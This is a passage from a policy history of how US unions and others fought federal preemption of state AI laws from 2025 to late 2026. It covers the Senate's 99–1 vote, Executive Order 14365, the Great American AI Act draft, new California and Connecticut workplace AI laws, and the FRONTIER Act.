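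Other unions objected the same day. The longshore workers' union, the ILWU, wrote that the new version would still block states from protecting workers against automation, and the Writers Guild of America East told members to call their senators. Cantwell's staff collected these statements, along with others from child-safety and consumer groups, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*.

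### The night of the vote

Senators spent June 30 and the following night in a "vote-a-rama," a long series of votes on amendments to a budget bill. During the day Republicans appeared closer to keeping a modified pause, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins* (2025). Blackburn abandoned the deal that evening, less than 24 hours after making it. In a statement quoted in Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025), she said the provision was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives."

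Cruz took the floor at 4:04 a.m. on July 1, according to the Senate Press Gallery's log (2025). He said that the compromise had been "set to pass" a few hours earlier, that President Trump had called it "a terrific agreement," and that the other side had then backed out. He withdrew the compromise and said that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter." He suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's new amendment, number 2814, by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted.

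Blackburn instead asked for a recorded vote, and the Senate adopted the amendment 99–1 at 4:24 a.m. Cruz voted for it. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had announced on Sunday that he would not run again, voted against it. Tillis did not speak in the short debate. Loyalty to the president's legislation does not explain his vote, because he voted against the whole bill later that day.

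Amendment 2814 did the same thing as the amendment the AFL-CIO had endorsed. Its entire operative text was "Strike section 40012," which removed both the pause and the $500 million. Cantwell had first filed her amendment with Markey and then introduced "the same amendment" with Blackburn, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The new filing listed Blackburn, a Republican, first.

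The Senate passed the bill later on July 1 by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version on July 3, and Trump signed the bill without the moratorium on July 4.

### Who defeated the moratorium

The Senate was much more evenly divided than the 99–1 vote suggests. Once Cruz had withdrawn the compromise and joined the other side, Republicans who favored the moratorium had nothing to gain by defending it. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, opposed the moratorium. Brown and O'Brien's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* quotes its chief executive, James Steyer, as saying that hours earlier "it looked like the moratorium might have survived." Brett Guthrie, who had sponsored the House version, promised to keep trying.

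The Senate was probably split almost evenly before the deal collapsed. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed the moratorium, and the Texas Tribune (2025) named Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as leading Republican opponents. Together they would have had 51 votes to strike it, a bare majority. Without Blackburn they would have had 50, and a tie defeats an amendment, as happened that same night to a proposal to remove school vouchers from the bill.

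If the other three had been the only Republicans to oppose the compromise, Vance could have broken a tie in its favor. But Susan Collins of Maine also sponsored the amendment to strike, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). If she had also opposed the compromise, it would have failed even with Blackburn's support. Cruz's claim that it "would have passed easily" is therefore doubtful, though Blackburn's change of mind clearly ended the attempt to save it.

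Republican state officials probably had the most influence on that decision. Seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop the moratorium, and 40 attorneys general from both parties opposed it. On June 18, the day of the unions' joint letter, Blackburn and Cantwell held a public discussion with the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington. Before the vote, Blackburn said she regretted that the compromise did not protect governors, state legislators and attorneys general. She also mentioned House members who had raised concerns.

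She then praised states for protecting children online and entertainers' names and likenesses, and complained that Congress had done neither. This suggests that child-safety groups and the music industry also mattered. More than 130 child-safety and consumer-protection organizations had attacked the burden test on June 30, and Songwriters of North America had called the compromise too friendly to technology companies. On the right, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and the lawyer Mike Davis said that lobbyists had put a "semi-truck sized" loophole in the compromise.

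The dispute over broadband money also affected the outcome. Axios' *Senate strikes AI moratorium* (2025) reports that some Republicans objected that the pause endangered popular internet grants. The parliamentarian's demand for a rewrite then kept the provision unsettled until days before the vote. The final text addressed much of the Republicans' objection, so broadband money alone cannot explain why the compromise failed.

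There is less evidence that the unions changed any senator's vote. Blackburn did not mention workers, unions or workplace software in her speech. Cantwell attached the Teamsters' letter to a press release and circulated the AFL-CIO's statement, but she already opposed the moratorium. Democratic senators also opposed the whole bill, so there is no sign that the unions had to stop any of them from defecting. Cruz blamed Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, an AFL-CIO affiliate. But he named her alongside China, California's governor and other opponents unpopular with Republicans, and left out the Republican governors, so his list is poor evidence of who persuaded senators.

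Some Republican dissenters argued that the moratorium would endanger jobs, as The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reported. Sean O'Brien had made the same main argument in the Teamsters' appeal to Republican readers, and this overlap is the best evidence of the unions' influence. The unions also helped make the opposition unusually broad, against a provision that the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI* shows the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and the National Retail Federation backed. But the senator whose defection ended the compromise cited children, performers and state officials as the reason. Private lobbying may also have had effects that left no public record.

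## Unions against later preemption attempts, July 2025 to December 2026

After the Senate vote, supporters of preemption turned to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), an annual defense bill that attracts unrelated provisions because it usually passes. On November 20, 2025, the AFL-CIO (2025) asked representatives to oppose adding any provision that would stop states from regulating AI. Liz Shuler, the federation's president, called it "outrageous" that technology companies wanted Congress to "relitigate this issue" months after the 99–1 vote.

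Shuler wrote, without discussing a specific text, that preemption would bring the states' work to a "screeching halt" and undo protections already in force. A clause like the House moratorium would have done much of that, but a narrower one might not have. She also cited a Gallup poll in which 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if that slowed AI development. The poll shows support for regulation, but not whether people want states or Congress to regulate.

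On December 3 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the Transport Workers Union and Working Partnerships USA, a Silicon Valley worker advocacy group, asked the leaders of both chambers to keep preemption out of the NDAA and "any other must-pass bills" in a letter posted online by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). They repeated the AFL-CIO's warnings about surveillance and algorithmic firing, but put job losses first, including hundreds of longshore jobs lost to port automation. Few state AI laws would have prevented such losses. Job losses are a stronger argument for protecting state rules that require a human operator, which transport unions have sought in several states.

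The NDAA text released on December 7 contained no preemption provision. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter that several unions later signed, attributes this to a revolt by state legislators, attorneys general and the public, and does not single out unions.

### The executive order of December 2025

Four days later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Weintraub's *Trump’s AI Executive Order*, a law firm's guide for employers, explains that the order did not itself preempt any state law. Only Congress, or an agency using powers that Congress gave it, can do that.

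The order instead told officials to pressure the states. The attorney general had to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary had to identify the laws the administration considered onerous. States with such laws could lose part of their remaining BEAD broadband money, and agencies had to consider similar conditions on other grants. The task force would still have to convince a judge that a state law violated the Constitution or conflicted with existing federal law, and an agency cannot add conditions to a grant without authority from Congress.

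The attorney general set up the task force on January 9, 2026, but by September it had not filed a lawsuit challenging any state AI law, according to Epstein Becker Green (2026), a firm that advises employers. In April, the Justice Department did join xAI's suit against Colorado's AI Act. Colorado's attorney general then joined xAI and the department in asking the court to pause the case because the legislature might replace the law.

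Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026. The new law, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the original requirements for risk management programs and annual impact assessments and relies on notice and disclosure. Colorado workers therefore lost protections that Congress had declined to take away. Federal pressure may have contributed, but it was not the only cause, because legislators had already delayed the original law in August 2025, in a special session meant to rewrite it.

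### The White House framework and the unions' federal floor

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress four pages of legislative recommendations. It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to preserve laws on consumer protection and child safety, along with generally applicable laws. The Blackburn–Cruz compromise had used a similar burden test. Under the recommendations, a law like Illinois's on AI in employment would have been preempted if Congress or a court thought its burden was undue.

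Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) reports that union leaders criticized the call for preemption and the plan to speed up permits for data centers. The framework proposed no protections against AI-related discrimination or safety hazards at work, but it did call for a federal law against unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or likeness. The actors' union had already won limits on such copies in its contracts.

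Unions can win some protections through bargaining. The Culinary Workers Union, for instance, won advance notice of new technology in casinos. But AFT president Randi Weingarten pointed out that only about 10 percent of American workers have a union, and that without a law, unions have to win them "contract by contract."

Unlike the unions that objected to data centers, the building-trades unions favor building them because the work employs their members. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reported this support at the AFL-CIO's national convention in June, where AI dominated much of the conversation and leaders of the 65 member unions called for significant regulation. A union can consistently support both data center construction and AI regulation, but a bill that paired preemption with faster construction permits might have divided the federation.

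In April 2026, 40 organizations, including the AFL-CIO, SEIU and the Communications Workers of America, also asked Congress to pass a law setting a federal floor, a national minimum standard that leaves states free to enact stronger rules. The federal minimum wage works this way, since a state may set a higher wage but employers may not pay less than the federal one. "Federal legislation should be a floor, not a ceiling," the organizations wrote in a letter the Economic Policy Institute published as *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).

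The AFL-CIO had outlined its principles for such legislation in October 2025, covering privacy, transparency, safety, accountability, training, and workers' and civil rights. In them, the federation also asks lawmakers to protect states' authority to regulate, according to a summary by its Union Label and Service Trades Department.

The demand for a floor improved on the unions' 2025 position, because defending state authority does nothing for a warehouse worker in a state with no AI laws. The signatories of the April letter acknowledged that "not all states are taking action." The demand was a weaker response to companies that sell software nationwide. A vendor would have to meet the federal minimum and then whatever each state added, so its savings from a federal standard would depend on how many states added nothing. The signatories also did not say what employers would have to do, so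 the cost is impossible to estimate. They described the executive order as an attempt to "block states from protecting their own residents," though the order left every state law in force.

### The Great American AI Act

The next proposal offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had defended the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act to get comments before introducing a bill.

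The draft would have regulated companies that develop the most advanced, or "frontier," AI models. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and hire federally licensed auditors. In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model.

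In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan argued that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50, so "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." This was a better argument than supporters had for the moratorium, because the draft contained a national standard. But the standard dealt with catastrophes. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives the threshold as death or injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The draft contained no rules for employers that use software to hire, monitor or fire people.

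Whether states could have kept their own rules for those employers depended on the meaning of "development." The draft's definition, quoted in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), covers what a developer does to a model before deployment, including setting its training objectives, training it and deciding whether it is safe to release. The preemption clause exempted generally applicable laws, common-law remedies and laws on the use of AI after deployment. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists "labor and workplace protections" as an example of the generally applicable laws it would preserve. A state law written only for workplace AI would instead have needed the exemption for use after deployment.

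Epstein Becker Green thought such laws would most likely survive, including New York City's hiring law and those in Illinois, Colorado and Connecticut. Bullock was less confident because he expected courts to look at what a law does in practice. He pointed to *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court rejected a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate, a power federal law reserved to Congress. By the same logic, a state could not avoid preemption by regulating the sale of software if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly preempt Colorado's replacement law and some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions.

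Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies the difficult cases as laws that require documents or risk assessments before the deployment of systems that employers later use. A vendor could have argued that such duties regulate development. But Illinois's notice rule looks safe on either view, because no one has to change the software for an employer to tell applicants that it ranked them. A requirement that a manager review a dismissal looks safe for the same reason. New York City's audit law also looks safe, because it does not require employers to fix a biased tool. The draft would therefore have left states with most of the power over surveillance and automated decisions that the unions had defended in 2025.

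The unions still rejected the draft Great American AI Act. Weingarten and Sara Nelson, president of the Association of Flight Attendants, said their answer was "simple: Hard no," echoing the AFL-CIO's statement. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, they called the draft a giveaway to "a handful of trillion-dollar companies" that would block "responsible state laws," but they did not name a workplace law it would block.

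They also did not mention the draft's provisions for workers. Federal law already requires many employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Under the draft, if AI was a "substantial factor" in the layoff, the employer would also have had to describe the AI, estimate the share of job losses it caused and report any retraining it had offered, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The draft would have required only disclosure. California's unions were sponsoring a state bill on the same subject at the time.

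### The letter from more than 130 groups

Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, organized a more detailed response on June 18. More than 130 groups signed it, including SEIU, AFSCME, the AFT, the Communications Workers and the Writers Guild of America West. They approved of some of the federal rules and the money for workforce training, but said Congress could pass these without preemption and should not have to "buy them" from the industry.

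They argued mainly that nobody can separate development from deployment. If a state forbids an AI model to explain how to build a bioweapon, they wrote, the developer has to train it not to, so the rule regulates development. They noted that critics of a California child-safety bill had already complained that it would force companies to change how they train models, even though its text was about deployment. Bullock shared much of this concern. It applies much less to rules on how employers behave than to rules on how models behave. The groups mentioned biased hiring, but the laws they gave as examples of those endangered were about other subjects, such as state safety requirements for self-driving vehicles and Tennessee's ELVIS Act.

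The groups also argued that companies could benefit from preemption without winning in court, because a state attorney general facing years of litigation might decide not to enforce a law. This is a serious objection for workplace laws too, because "specifically regulating" was new wording in a federal preemption statute and courts had never interpreted it. A law that courts eventually upheld could still go unenforced for much of the three years. But the groups were wrong to say that the draft was no narrower than earlier proposals. The House moratorium would have suspended Illinois's notice rule for ten years, and the draft probably would not have affected it.

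Unions were only part of the opposition. The House Democrats' AI commission came out against the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also reports opposition from industry. By September, the sponsors still had not introduced the draft as a bill.

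### California and Connecticut use the power they kept

While Congress debated preemption, unions asked state legislatures for new AI laws, with little success at first in California. On October 13, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) quotes his objection that the bill's rules were too broad. A wider bill on automated decisions stalled in the legislature.

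State senator Jerry McNerney reintroduced the No Robo Bosses Act in February 2026, revised to meet the governor's objections. The first version would have required employers to notify workers about automated systems used in employment decisions generally. The new one, SB 947, requires notice after an employer uses a system to discipline or fire someone. It keeps the ban on relying solely on software for those decisions, requires a person to verify the grounds independently, and lets workers sue. The legislature passed it 53–14 and 28–10, and Newsom signed it on September 30.

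He signed several other union-backed bills the same day, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), the AFL-CIO's state body. They ban AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms and software that infers workers' emotions, and they require employers to tell workers more about layoffs caused by AI. Another bill, sponsored by the California Nurses Association, keeps clinical decisions with licensed professionals. These laws address complaints about bathroom monitoring and nurses' judgment that the AFL-CIO made in its 2025 letters.

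Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions won seven of the nine AI bills on their priority list. Newsom vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers. The evidence of union influence is much better in California than in the US Senate. Unions sponsored the bills and told Newsom, who was expected to run for president, that his decisions would affect their support. The revisions to SB 947 also matter because they gave him a narrower bill than the one he had previously vetoed.

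Some businesses opposed this kind of law on economic grounds. Rob Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy group, said in a statement quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the AFL-CIO's efforts to limit productivity gains from AI would slow wage and economic growth. That objection fits some of California's new laws better than others. One prevents the state university system from replacing faculty with AI, which could rule out real savings. Checking the evidence before firing someone takes a manager some time, but the employer can still automate the work.

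Connecticut passed a more limited law, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in May 2026. Since October 2026, employers there have had to tell the state whether AI or other technology contributed to a mass layoff. From October 2027, they must also tell workers and applicants about certain automated systems used in decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal. The law does not apply to scheduling or productivity monitoring, two of the unions' main complaints. In Illinois, the human rights department withdrew its proposed rules on what employers' notices about AI must contain in June 2026.

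The House moratorium would have made most of these new requirements unenforceable, because they single out software. Under the Great American AI Act, California could probably have enforced SB 947.

### The FRONTIER Act and preemption after the midterms

Obernolte and Trahan continued with the part of their draft about frontier models. On July 23, 2026, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. It would have set uniform national standards for transparency, audits, incident reporting and catastrophic risk. The sponsors still wanted to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations," according to their summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill focused on a few large developers, so it had even less to do with the workplace laws that unions cared about.

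House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The demand for federal standards that states could exceed had spread well beyond labor. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other AI safety, consumer and civic groups asked the Senate for binding standards of this kind.

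Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act does not preempt stronger state laws. Neither do two rival frontier bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the bipartisan draft SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." They did not credit unions with the shift, and its timing does not show whether unions deserve credit, since safety groups, state officials and other Democrats had pressed for the same change.

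As of December 4, 2026, Congress had enacted neither general preemption of state AI laws nor any of the three bills. All three focus on the developers of advanced models, so they would not give workers the minimum federal standards for surveillance and automated decisions that unions had requested in April. Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterms. When they take over in January, supporters of preemption will need more Democratic votes than they did in 2025. Trahan said she was still talking to Obernolte, who had not formally joined the revised bill.
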